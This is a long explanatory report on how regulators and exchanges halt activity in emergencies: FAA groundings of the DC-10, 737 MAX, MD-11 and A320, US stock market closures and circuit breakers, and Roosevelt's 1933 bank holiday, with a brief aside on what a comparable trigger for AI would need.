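On the evening of 5 June the FAA confirmed cracks in two more American Airlines DC-10s. Inspectors had already passed both planes, and mechanics had reportedly not used forklifts on either. FAA head Langhorne Bond suspended the DC-10's type certificate at 2:20 the next morning, and a regional official handed the order to the manufacturer's president in Los Angeles at 3:48 a.m. Bond said the new cracks had changed his view from a "high likelihood of no risk" to "a sufficient likelihood of risk". The FAA later reviewed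 the maintenance reports and concluded that faulty maintenance had caused these cracks after all. The order was still defensible because the inspections the FAA had relied on had missed them.

The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, called the order "extreme and unwarranted". It complained that the FAA had grounded all DC-10s when only the shorter-range version had shown defects, Time reported.

The order set no end date and was to last until the FAA found that the aircraft met its certification rules. The FAA lifted it on 13 July with new directives that set conditions for flying. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (NTSB, 1979) reprints them. Before flying again, airlines had to inspect the pylons and the mechanism that moves the slats, which are panels on the front of the wing that add lift at low speed. They also had to make the stall warning use sensors from both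 sides of the aircraft. Further pylon inspections were due every 100 to 3,000 flying hours, and the FAA wanted the results within 24 hours. Airlines had another 1,500 flying hours to add a second stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall.

### Europe reopens first

Other governments quickly suspended their own DC-10s after the FAA acted, but they let them fly again before the FAA did. On 18 June, officials from 14 countries met 13 airlines in Zurich and approved an inspection and maintenance programme. Britain let its DC-10s return to service the next day, and other European countries did the same. The FAA had closed US airspace to foreign DC-10s on 6 June and refused to reopen it, so for more than three weeks European airlines could fly the aircraft elsewhere but not to the United States.

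Several of them sued, and in 1981 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the FAA had broken the law. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, countries must accept one another's airworthiness certificates unless the issuing country's requirements fall below an agreed minimum. The FAA had never claimed that Europe's requirements fell below it. It relied instead on an article allowing a country to close its airspace in an emergency. The judges held that this article covers closing airspace to all aircraft, as the United States later did in 2001, but not banning one model because of doubts about its safety.

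No regulator can ground an aircraft type worldwide by itself. The country where an aircraft is registered decides whether to ground it, and other countries can mostly only set an example. In 1979 the FAA set the example by grounding the DC-10, since it was an American design that the FAA had approved. In 2019 other regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX first, which put pressure on the FAA to follow.

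### The 737 MAX and the argument over evidence

Lion Air Flight 610, a nearly new 737 MAX, crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a flight-control program, but airlines continued to fly the MAX. According to Business Jet Traveler, MCAS could force the aircraft into a dive and potentially cause a crash if a sensor gave false readings.

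A second MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day and Europe the day after that, but the FAA did not. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), dated 11 March, told other regulators that the agency had sent staff to help the investigation. Miller and Gillies (2019) reported in *Boeing 737 Max 8s grounded in US, Canada after crashes* that the FAA maintained it had no data showing the jets to be unsafe.

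By 13 March about 40 countries had banned the MAX. Canada joined them that day, and a few hours later President Trump announced a US grounding. Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) called this a retreat from the FAA's repeated assurances that the aircraft was safe. Boeing said it had recommended the grounding, partly to reassure passengers. Perez notes that the FAA was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act.

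The FAA said it grounded the 737 MAX because of new evidence. *FAA emergency order grounding 737 MAX planes*, a copy of the order posted on an online forum, cites wreckage from the Ethiopian crash that showed how the crew or the aircraft's systems had configured the plane just after take-off. It also cites newly refined satellite data that showed the plane's flight path more precisely. Together these indicated "some similarities" with the Lion Air crash. A week later the FAA (2019) gave other regulators the same reason.

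It is hard to tell how much the FAA's decision was driven by the new data and how much by foreign pressure. The data and the Canadian ban arrived on the same day, and the FAA had reason to act on either. The pressure was practical as well as political, because US airlines could no longer fly the MAX to countries that had banned it. Some of those bans on foreign aircraft were legally doubtful under the D.C. Circuit's reading of the Chicago Convention, but that reading does not bind other governments. The US order also covered foreign MAX aircraft in US territory, but few airlines had reason to object because most other regulators had already grounded the model.

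The other regulators thought that two crashes of a new model in five months were enough reason to ground it. The FAA wanted physical evidence that connected the crashes. When it acted, it still had no proof, only similarities that, in its words, warranted investigating "the possibility of a shared cause".

Let *p* be the probability that the model has a dangerous fault, *h* the expected harm from one more day of flying if it does, and *c* the cost of keeping the fleet on the ground for a day. Grounding is worthwhile when *p* × *h* is greater than *c*. If a faulty fleet would do ten times as much harm per day as a grounding costs, a regulator should ground it when the probability of a fault is above 10%. This is the case for acting on a pattern, and the same reasoning underlies Robinson's remark about the airlines' money. Unlike a crash, a mistaken grounding can also be reversed within days.

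One argument for waiting is that crashes sometimes cluster by chance, so a regulator who grounds a model after every cluster will sometimes ground a safe one. Without a suspected cause, nobody knows what to repair, so the grounding has no obvious end. A court may also block a broad order. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month US ban on deepwater drilling because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. According to Perez, the government withdrew the ban and issued another to the same effect.

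The FAA's wait gained very little. US airlines got two more days of flying than if the FAA had followed China, before a grounding that lasted 20 months. No MAX crashed in those two days. The two earlier crashes were 132 days apart. If that interval reflected the true rate, flying the whole world fleet for two more days carried about a 1.5% chance of another crash, and the chance for the US fleet alone was lower. This estimate is crude because it rests on a single interval, but it suggests that the two-day dispute got more attention than it deserved.

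The longer delay, after the Lion Air crash, did far more harm. The FAA's November directive had already described how MCAS could bring down an aircraft. If regulators had grounded the MAX then and kept it down until Boeing changed the software, the Ethiopian crash would not have happened. In their defense, they had only one accident to go on and believed, wrongly, that warning pilots would be enough. The stronger lesson is that regulators should ground an aircraft when they have a plausible mechanism for a crash and an untested remedy, without waiting for a second similar crash.

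### Twenty months to meet the conditions

The FAA grounded the MAX first and worked out the conditions for returning it to service afterwards. Perez attributes the crashes to a flaw in the whole system, involving MCAS, its sensor, the pilots and the FAA's process for approving the design, so replacing a part would not have been enough.

A review panel led by Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, examined that process with regulators from nine other countries. According to The Air Current's summary of the panel's October 2019 findings, the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and Boeing staff who handled approvals on the FAA's behalf showed "signs of undue pressure". Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and respond to the relevant malfunction within four seconds. The FAA therefore had to re-examine judgements it had left to the manufacturer, while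 regulators in other countries watched.

The FAA reviewed the 737 MAX's automated flight controls for 20 months before lifting the ban on 18 November 2020. The *Rescission of Emergency Order of Prohibition* (FAA, 2020) took effect for US-registered aircraft only when the agency published a new airworthiness directive, which replaced the ban on the whole model with requirements for each aircraft. The *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (FAA, 2020) required airlines to make the corrections before further flight, give pilots new training and complete maintenance work. Airlines could return aircraft to service one at a time as they finished the work on each.

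The FAA had done something similar with the Boeing 787 in 2013, grounding it after two battery incidents until airlines had modified the battery system. Perez points out that neither order set a date for the aircraft's return or required the accident investigation to be finished first. Airlines could fly the aircraft again once they had removed the danger. This gave Boeing and its customers a strong incentive to solve the problem, but they could not know how long it would take. By October 2019, more than 300 new MAX aircraft were parked at Boeing sites, undelivered.

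### The MD-11: grounding before the cause is known

On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo plane crashed on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, after its left engine and pylon came off. The same thing had happened in Chicago 46 years earlier to a DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, which had a similar pylon. Early reports gave 14 deaths, but AirlineGeeks' *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Flights* puts the toll at 15.

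This time the FAA acted after a single crash. Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, recommended a grounding, and UPS and FedEx parked their MD-11s before the government required it (Duster, 2025, *Some UPS and FedEx planes are grounded*). The FAA issued an emergency directive on 8 November. Six days later it extended the directive to the remaining DC-10s and the related MD-10s because their pylons were similar. It acknowledged in the directive that the cause was still under investigation.

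Broderick (2025), in *MD-11 Fleet Grounded While UPS Probe Continues*, explained that the advantage of this approach was that it gave investigators time to look for a cause without risking another such accident. In the inequality, *c* was unusually low because the MD-11 was an old freighter that few companies flew, and the airlines had already stopped flying it. The FAA may also have learned from the MAX, but its prompt action does not show that it would ground a popular passenger aircraft as readily on the evidence of one crash.

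Because the FAA acted early, the halt was open-ended. Under the directive, an MD-11 could fly again once its operator had inspected and repaired it by a method the FAA approved. Boeing had to develop that method while investigators studied the wreckage, where they found metal fatigue in the pylon. AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations* (2026) reported that FedEx, which had 29 MD-11s, said the grounding could cost it up to $175 million. UPS retired its MD-11 fleet in January 2026.

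In April McGarvey (2026), the congressman for Louisville, urged the FAA never to let the MD-11 fly again. FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reported that the FAA instead approved Boeing's procedure, which required airlines to replace a structural component before returning the aircraft to service. FedEx flew a short test flight from Memphis and resumed commercial flights on 10 May.

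### The A320: a software fix for thousands of aircraft

The largest of the four cases began with a non-fatal incident on 30 October 2025. A JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly dropped, injuring several people, according to NPR's *Airbus calls for ‘immediate’ software upgrade to A320 aircraft* (2025). Airbus analysed the event and suspected the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls needed.

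Four weeks passed between the incident and the order, but Airbus acted soon after it suspected a cause. On Friday 28 November, after talks with regulators, it sent an eight-page alert to hundreds of operators. People familiar with the matter told reporters that the link to the JetBlue incident was "possible but unproven" and had emerged only late that week. EASA made the alert compulsory the same day, with a deadline of the next flight after 29 November, and the FAA copied EASA's requirements into its own directive that day under an agreement between the two authorities. EASA took the lead because Airbus is European, and the regulators did not split publicly as they had in 2019.

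Regulators grounded only the A320s with the suspect software, not the whole type. Aircraft without it could keep flying (ch-aviation, 2025). An affected aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site, but otherwise had to stay on the ground.

For most aircraft, the fix was to restore the previous version of the software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) applied to 2,007 US aircraft, of which about 550 might need work. The agency estimated that the work would take three hours of labour per aircraft, costing $255 each and about $140,000 across the US fleet. That figure excludes parts and disrupted flights, and the order came on the busy Thanksgiving weekend. Even so, the fix was far cheaper than the MAX's, because a safe earlier version already existed and nobody had to design, test and certify a new one.

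The chief executive of the Saudi airline Flyadeal said he received the alert at about 9 p.m. and was back at work half an hour later. By Monday fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 aircraft still needed work, according to Daily Sabah's *Majority of recalled A320 jets received required update*. The delays came mostly from hardware. As a precaution against cyberattacks, mechanics had to carry a data loader into each cockpit and connect it by cable, and at least one large airline did not have enough loaders. Some older aircraft needed a new computer. Colombia's Avianca stopped selling tickets for travel before 8 December.

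Airbus also lacked a complete, current record of which software each aircraft was running, even though the industry tracks individual parts. The order to stop therefore went out before anyone had a full list of the aircraft it covered. Airbus's first alert did not list serial numbers, so airlines had to check their own fleets, and at least one Finnair flight waited on the tarmac while staff did so. Engineers needed about 24 hours to identify the affected aircraft, and several airlines then lowered their estimates of how many they had.

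## Stock exchange closures and automatic trading halts

Trading stops automatically across all US stock exchanges for 15 minutes if share prices fall by 7% in a day. No one has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, as someone must before grounding an aircraft type. Exchanges have also closed by order, at the outbreak of the First World War and after the attacks of September 2001. Those closures lasted much longer and were prompted by dangers that no existing rule covered.

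### Closing by order in 1914 and 2001

On 31 July 1914, as the European powers mobilised for war, the governors of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) decided not to open for trading. European investors were selling their large holdings of American stocks and bonds for cash, which they could then take out of the country as gold. London's exchange had closed that morning, so New York was the last big market where they could sell. The NYSE was a private association, so its governors could close it without a statute, although the Treasury Secretary, William McAdoo, supported them.

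The closure lasted more than four months. Bond trading resumed on 28 November and share trading on 12 December, at first with minimum prices. While the exchange was closed, some brokers still traded shares in New Street, behind the building.

The September 2001 attacks on the World Trade Center, a few blocks from the NYSE, damaged telephone and data lines and destroyed the offices of several trading firms. The exchanges, in consultation with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, stayed shut from 11 September until Monday 17 September, the longest closure since the bank closure of March 1933. Exchanges and brokers tested their connections over the weekend before reopening. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 7.1% on the first day back, less than the 10% that would then have triggered an automatic halt.

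### Section 12(k) and the President's part

The government did not order the exchanges to close in either case, although it has had the power to do so for decades under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act. The current text, reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 119-121*, allows the SEC to issue three kinds of order.

| SEC order | Maximum length | The President's part |
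|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in one security | 10 business days | None |
| Suspend all trading | 90 calendar days | Must tell the SEC that he does not disapprove before the order takes effect, and can end it later |
| Change or suspend market rules in an emergency | 10 business days, or up to 30 calendar days if the emergency continues | Can end it |

Until 1990 the SEC needed the President's approval to stop all trading, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Registration requirements for securities*. The President no longer has to formally endorse a closure, but the change probably saves little time, because the SEC still has to wait for his answer. The SEC must also consult the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the futures regulator unless the emergency makes that impracticable, but the Act contains no such exception for the President. If nobody could reach him, the SEC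 could issue an emergency order of the third kind, but it could not use its express power to close the whole market.

The section also lets the SEC issue an emergency order without first publishing a draft and inviting comments. Brokers who trade in violation of any order under the section break the law. A court can suspend an order only after a hearing before a panel of judges, and only if the SEC acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. The judges must rely on the information the SEC had when it acted, which protects a decision that was reasonable at the time but later looks mistaken. The power does not cover "exempted securities", which include US government bonds.

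The SEC first used its emergency powers in September 2001, to help the market reopen. It relaxed several rules, including limits on how companies could buy back their own shares. Such orders then expired after 10 business days and could not be extended, according to an older text of *Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934*. That November, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2001) proposed allowing 30 business days, and up to 90 calendar days in some circumstances. In 2004, Congress set a shorter limit of 30 calendar days. The definition of an emergency, which had covered wild price swings and failures in settling trades, now also includes any major disturbance that stops the markets from functioning.

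### From the 1987 crash to an automatic rule

On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded that disappearing buyers and failing systems had themselves interrupted trading. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group* (2021), a study by the US exchanges and their advisers, quotes the task force's recommendation that markets plan coordinated halts beforehand instead of leaving interruptions to "chaos and system failure". In 1988 the exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breaker, a rule that halts all trading in shares when prices fall by a set amount. They have revised it several times.

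| From | Index | Triggers | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow | Falls of 250 and 400 points (about 12% and 19%) | 1 hour, 2 hours |
| January 1997 | Dow | Falls of 350 and 550 points (about 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes, 1 hour |
| April 1998 | Dow | Falls of 10%, 20% and 30% | Up to 1 hour, up to 2 hours, rest of the day |
| April 2013 | S&P 500 | Falls of 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

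The early triggers were fixed numbers of points, so as the market rose, smaller percentage falls could set them off. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow, by then only 4.54%, stopped trading at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed half an hour later, prices dropped another 200 points, and the second trigger closed the market for the day at 3:30 p.m. SEC staff found little sign that buyers had disappeared, and noted that the Dow had fallen as far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Because the two triggers were close together, traders knew after the first halt that a modest further fall would stop trading until the next morning, which may have encouraged them to sell.

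The exchanges responded by setting much wider triggers, which did not halt trading in the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. The Dow dropped about 9% in the early afternoon and rebounded within minutes, and some shares briefly traded for one cent. The first trigger required a 10% drop and did not apply after 2:30 p.m., while the worst of the fall came between 2:32 and 2:45. The only pause was at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), whose own software stopped trading in a major stock index future for five seconds.

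The present levels are a compromise between the triggers of 1997 and those of 1998. The exchanges also replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies that represents the market better. They introduced these rules as a pilot, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) records the NYSE's request to make them permanent. Settling the rules took three decades and involved two failures.

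### How today's rule works

Let *C* be the S&P 500's closing value on the previous day. The threshold for a fall of *d* is *C* × (1 − *d*). If the index closed at 6,000, the three thresholds for the next day are:

- Level 1: 6,000 × 0.93 = 5,580
- Level 2: 6,000 × 0.87 = 5,220
- Level 3: 6,000 × 0.80 = 4,800

All three thresholds are based on the previous day's close and stay fixed during the day. After a Level 1 halt at 5,580, the index would have to fall another 360 points, or about 6.5% of its new value, to reach Level 2.

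The halt itself is a sequence of electronic messages:

1. At 7 a.m. and again at 8 a.m., a central data processor calculates the thresholds and sends them to exchanges and traders.
2. From 9:30 a.m., when the market opens, the processor receives a new value of the S&P 500 every second and compares it with the thresholds.
3. If the index reaches 5,580, the processor announces a breach. Each exchange then sends a halt message for every share listed on it.
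4. Trading stops for 15 minutes. Traders can still submit and cancel many kinds of order, which the exchanges hold in a queue.
5. Each share's main exchange then runs an auction to find a price at which buyers and sellers match. Other exchanges resume trading in that share afterwards.

Levels 1 and 2 can each stop the market only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward, 35 minutes before the close. A fall to 4,800 ends trading for the day no matter when it happens.

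Separate limits apply to individual shares. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the agency approved the "Limit Up-Limit Down" system in May 2012 to prevent trades after large, sudden price moves. For most large companies, the system bars trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the preceding five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. This allows exchanges to respond to a faulty order or a collapse in one company's share price without stopping the rest of the market.

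Brokers must also be able to stop their own trading programs. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, made millions of unintended trades and lost the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's market access rule of 2010 already required brokers to keep automatic checks on the orders they sent to exchanges, and the SEC later fined Knight for breaking it. European Union rules are more explicit, requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

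### The four halts of March 2020

The present rule first stopped trading in March 2020, when the spread of COVID-19 caused four Level 1 halts in ten days, according to the Working Group.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

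The rule worked well mechanically. On each occasion, more than 9,000 shares and other exchange-traded products and about 900,000 options contracts stopped trading in time. Every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. Because staff at the exchanges and regulators could see the index approaching the threshold, they joined a conference call before each halt began and stayed on until trading resumed.

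Little trading got through after the halts began, and most of what did came from systems that did not stop at the same moment. Options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 such trades. The CME did not receive the central data feed, so its staff stopped trading in stock index futures by hand when they heard the announcement on the conference call. That took about a minute each time. Some 4,400 contracts traded in those gaps, and those trades stood.

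It is harder to tell whether the halts helped. Prices fell further after every one, but this doesn't show that the halts failed, because the rule is meant to give traders time to think and find buyers, not to hold prices up. The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and the auctions attracted about as much trading as normal openings. The WFE, a trade association for the world's exchanges, also found that markets steadied after the halts.

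Prices might have steadied without the halts, and neither body could test this. Both also represent exchanges, which designed the rule. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, looked at the same month and reached the opposite view. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, he told Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices neared the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The events of 16 March give his doubts some support. The rule stopped trading one second after the opening, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions, so there was hardly any trading to interrupt.

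### The magnet effect

Critics of circuit breakers worry that the prospect of a halt may cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. A trader who expects the market to close soon has a reason to sell now, and if many traders do so, prices reach the threshold for a halt faster. Economists call this the magnet effect because the threshold seems to pull prices toward it.

In an early version of the theory, *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, Subrahmanyam (1994) showed that traders who bring their sales forward to avoid a halt can make prices swing more widely. He also considered a halt that covers both a main market and a smaller "satellite" market. Traders may then move to the smaller market before the halt, which makes it harder to trade in the main one without moving the price.

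Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a fuller model and tested it on market data. They compared the same imaginary market with and without a circuit breaker. A halt forces investors to keep whatever they own until trading resumes, even if bad news arrives. As a halt becomes more likely, they become less willing to hold shares, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers. That fall brings the price closer to the threshold for a halt, which makes investors more anxious to sell.

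Under the model, prices should swing more near the threshold, sharp falls should become more likely than sharp rises, and trading should surge. To test this, Chen and colleagues used records of individual trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. With a previous close of 6,000, for example, an index of 5,700 is 120 points above Level 1. All three predictions broadly held, and the swings grew faster as the market got closer to the threshold. This method can use days when the market approached a threshold without reaching it, so it does not depend on a handful of halts.

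The Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and that on the days with halts the index kept falling afterwards but never reached 13%. This is a weak test, because a magnet effect need not pull prices all the way to the threshold every time, and the Working Group had only five days on which the index fell at least 6%. On one of those days the halt came within a second, so there was no gradual approach to the threshold to study. The evidence from Chen and colleagues is better. Markets usually become more volatile as they fall, with or without a circuit breaker, so their most informative result is that the effect accelerated close to the threshold.

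In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell far enough to trigger both halts on 4 January, the rule's first day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator withdrew the rule that night. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues examined prices and traders' behaviour on the two days and judged the halts a failure.

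The Chinese rule had the same weaknesses as the American rule of 1997. Its first threshold was low for a market with large daily swings, and its second was only two percentage points further down. When trading resumed after the first halt, investors had reason to sell before a second halt prevented them from selling until the next day. Two days of trading cannot prove that the rule caused the falls, since Chinese shares were already in a turbulent decline. But the evidence for a magnet effect is much stronger for low, closely spaced thresholds like China's than for the wider American ones.

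### The case for halts

According to a review by the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, in most theoretical models any stoppage is worse than uninterrupted trading, because prices cannot reflect new information while the market is shut. But uninterrupted trading may not be possible in a severe crash. In 1987 the realistic alternative to a halt was a market that failed in some places and kept going in others. After the 1997 halts, SEC staff similarly argued that circuit breakers should be reserved for falls so steep that exchanges might otherwise close one by one.

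A second argument is that a crash can resemble a bank run. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter point out in *Circuit breakers and market runs* (2024) that investors may sell shares only because they expect others to sell first, just as depositors rush to a bank they think others are about to empty. A pause gives everyone the same chance to reconsider. They add that economists still understand circuit breakers poorly.

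Chen would keep automatic halts. He told Vereckey that regulators should set wider thresholds in more volatile markets and look for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. Wider thresholds are easy to adopt. Using direct evidence would probably make halts better targeted, but it would require a more complicated measure or a person to interpret the evidence, and the present rule is quick because it needs neither.

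### Near misses in New York and frequent halts in Seoul

The US circuit breaker does not appear to have halted trading in 2025 or 2026, despite several steep falls. Money's *Could Automatic Trading Halts Stop a Stock Market Crash?* reported that investors worried about a halt in April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs. On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 closed 4.36% lower, its largest fall since April 2025, according to the Japanese news report *米国株が急落* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The index finished about 200 points above the Level 1 threshold. Nvidia's shares fell about 14% in another sell-off on 20 November, according to Sinkewicz's *Wall Street suffers historic losses as Dow, S&P 500 plunge into correction* (2026).

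South Korea has had far more halts. Its circuit breaker has thresholds at falls of 8%, 15% and 20% in the index, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The first two stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction, and the last closes the market for the day. The index must stay below the first threshold for a minute before the halt begins, so a momentary dip does not stop the market. On 6 November 2026 the exchange used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

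Korea also has a milder measure called a sidecar, which suspends only program trading (large batches of orders placed by computers). The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes one on 23 November. Futures on the country's main share index had been down at least 5% for a minute, so the exchange stopped program trading for five minutes while other trading continued.

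By that day the main index was about a third below its level during the halt of 28 July. The repeated halts had not prevented a long decline, though they were not designed to. Ten halts in a year suggest that an 8% threshold is too tight for so volatile a market, at least by Chen's standard. They also show that an exchange can routinely stop and restart an entire national market many times a year.

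### One number and a few exchanges

An automatic halt is possible because everyone accepts the same number as the trigger. The Working Group compared the S&P 500 with several other indices and with individual products such as futures. It preferred an index of many companies because one unusually large order can briefly distort the price of a single product. The index also closely measures what the rule is meant to control, a steep fall in share prices. Exchanges can monitor it second by second and, unlike aircraft regulators, do not need to investigate a cause before acting. Any comparable rule for AI would need a similar number.

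Because automatic trading halts depend on the S&P 500, the exchanges protect the index against failures. The central processor receives it through two main data feeds and a backup, and can switch between them. The Working Group also recommended a second, independent calculation of the index in case the first failed.

All US stock exchanges have adopted the same rule for automatic halts, as has FINRA, the industry body that oversees brokers, so traders cannot avoid a halt by moving to another exchange or by trading through brokers away from the exchanges. Exchange computers match buyers and sellers, so traders who ignore the order cannot keep trading there once the computers stop. The central processors run tests four times a year, and every exchange must take part in at least two. While preparing for a test in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening after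 a full-day closure, and they agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. By contrast, officials did not regularly rehearse the plan for clearing US airspace in a war, and by 2001 they had forgotten it.

A false alarm also does little harm, because a needless Level 1 halt stops trading for 15 minutes and ends without anyone having to declare the danger over. The exchanges can therefore accept a trigger that is sometimes wrong. They could not have accepted such a trigger for the closures of 1914 and 2001, because somebody had to decide whether it was safe to reopen.

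However, the rule can respond only to what the index measures. On the morning of 11 September 2001, the US stock market had not yet opened, so no fall in prices could have triggered a halt. The exchanges stayed closed because people judged that the situation in lower Manhattan required it.

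## The closure of every US bank in March 1933

At 1 a.m. on Monday 6 March 1933, two days after taking office, President Franklin D. Roosevelt ordered every bank in the United States to stop doing business. No bank reopened normally for a week, and the stock exchanges closed too. Roosevelt had a weaker legal basis than the FAA has when it grounds an aircraft type. He also faced a harder restart, because millions of depositors might demand their money as soon as the banks reopened.

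### How closures spread from Michigan

Banks lend out most of the money that customers deposit, so no bank can repay everyone at once in a run. In February 1933 Detroit's banks were facing one. The Union Guardian Trust Company needed a federal loan to survive, and the rescue plan required the carmaker Henry Ford to let other creditors be paid ahead of his company's $7.5 million deposit. Awalt (1969), who was Acting Comptroller of the Currency, the federal supervisor of nationally chartered banks, describes in *Recollections of the Banking Crisis in 1933* how he listened in on a telephone call in which Ford refused and said that if the trust company stayed shut, he would withdraw his deposits from the city's two largest national banks. Awalt decided that neither bank could open the next day, because Ford would get his money at the expense of other depositors. At about 1 a.m. on 14 February,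 Michigan's governor closed every bank in the state, in what officials called a "bank holiday".

Awalt had opposed a Michigan holiday because he expected it to spread. Silber (2009), in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?*, concludes that the closure started the panic it was meant to prevent, because it confirmed people's fears that banks were unsafe. Between 8 February and 8 March, the cash in public hands rose by about a third, from $5.47 billion to $7.25 billion. Ohio and Indiana announced that they would not follow Michigan, but Maryland closed its banks in late February. By the evening of 4 March, the Associated Press counted 28 states with their banks closed, 10 with some or most closed, and 11 that limited withdrawals, often to 5% of a deposit. (The count included the District of Columbia.)

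Closing banks one state at a time made matters worse, because depositors elsewhere could see that their own state might be next. They had reason to withdraw their money quickly, just as investors who expect a trading halt have reason to sell before it begins.

### Two presidents and a doubtful statute

President Herbert Hoover, whose term ended at noon on 4 March, could have closed the banks himself. On 2 March he asked the Federal Reserve Board about using the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law to control dealings with foreign countries. Hoover's Attorney General, William Mitchell, called the authority "a mere shoe string" and advised him to use it only if everyone consented and Congress would pass emergency legislation. Hoover therefore wanted Roosevelt to promise a special session of Congress. Roosevelt thought Hoover already had enough authority and refused to commit himself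 before taking office.

The deadlock lasted through 3 March, when the New York Reserve Bank lost more than $200 million in gold and $150 million in currency. According to Awalt, the Board's chairman and staff then spent the night persuading state governors to close their banks before morning. Pennsylvania's governor did not answer his telephone or his door, so they sent a fire engine to wake him.

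*Proclamation 2039* (Roosevelt, 1933) barred banks nationwide from paying out deposits, making loans, dealing in foreign currency or doing any other banking business until the end of 9 March. It covered the Reserve Banks, savings banks and credit unions. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine and, for individuals, up to ten years in prison. The Treasury could allow exceptions, and it soon issued rules to keep food moving. The text was adapted from a draft officials had prepared for Hoover.

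### Lawful, necessary or dangerous?

Walter Wyatt, the Board's general counsel, believed the 1917 Act gave the President all the power he needed. The passage Roosevelt cited let a president regulate or prohibit the "hoarding" of gold and currency, and people were withdrawing cash to hoard it. Awalt adds that an earlier Federal Reserve lawyer had some of the wording inserted in 1918 so that the government could one day ban gold exports. Wyatt had studied the question in 1932, but the Board's chairman told him to answer orally. The chairman feared that Hoover was nervous enough to use the power if he saw a memorandum confirming it.

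The case against Wyatt's reading is stronger. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) observes that the Act seemed meant only for wartime. The passage Roosevelt cited also did not mention ordinary loans or payments, which he had stopped. On 9 March, Congress amended the Act to cover "any other period of national emergency" and "payments by banking institutions". Congress would hardly have needed to add both if the old wording had clearly covered them.

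A defender of Roosevelt could accept this and still argue that he had to act. Waiting for Congress would have left the banks to the states for several more days while a run drained the central bank's gold. Mitchell had given Hoover similar advice, that a president might act on doubtful authority if Congress was ready to approve it.

In the first section of the Emergency Banking Act of 9 March, Congress approved everything Roosevelt and his Treasury Secretary had done under the 1917 provision since 4 March. Awalt was the only witness before the Senate committee, which met at 2 p.m. and asked few questions. Roosevelt signed the Act at 8:30 that evening and extended the closure indefinitely. The vote settled the legal problem, but it was a weak check on the President because, if Congress had refused, the closure would have expired that night and the banks would have faced their depositors again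 with no new source of cash.

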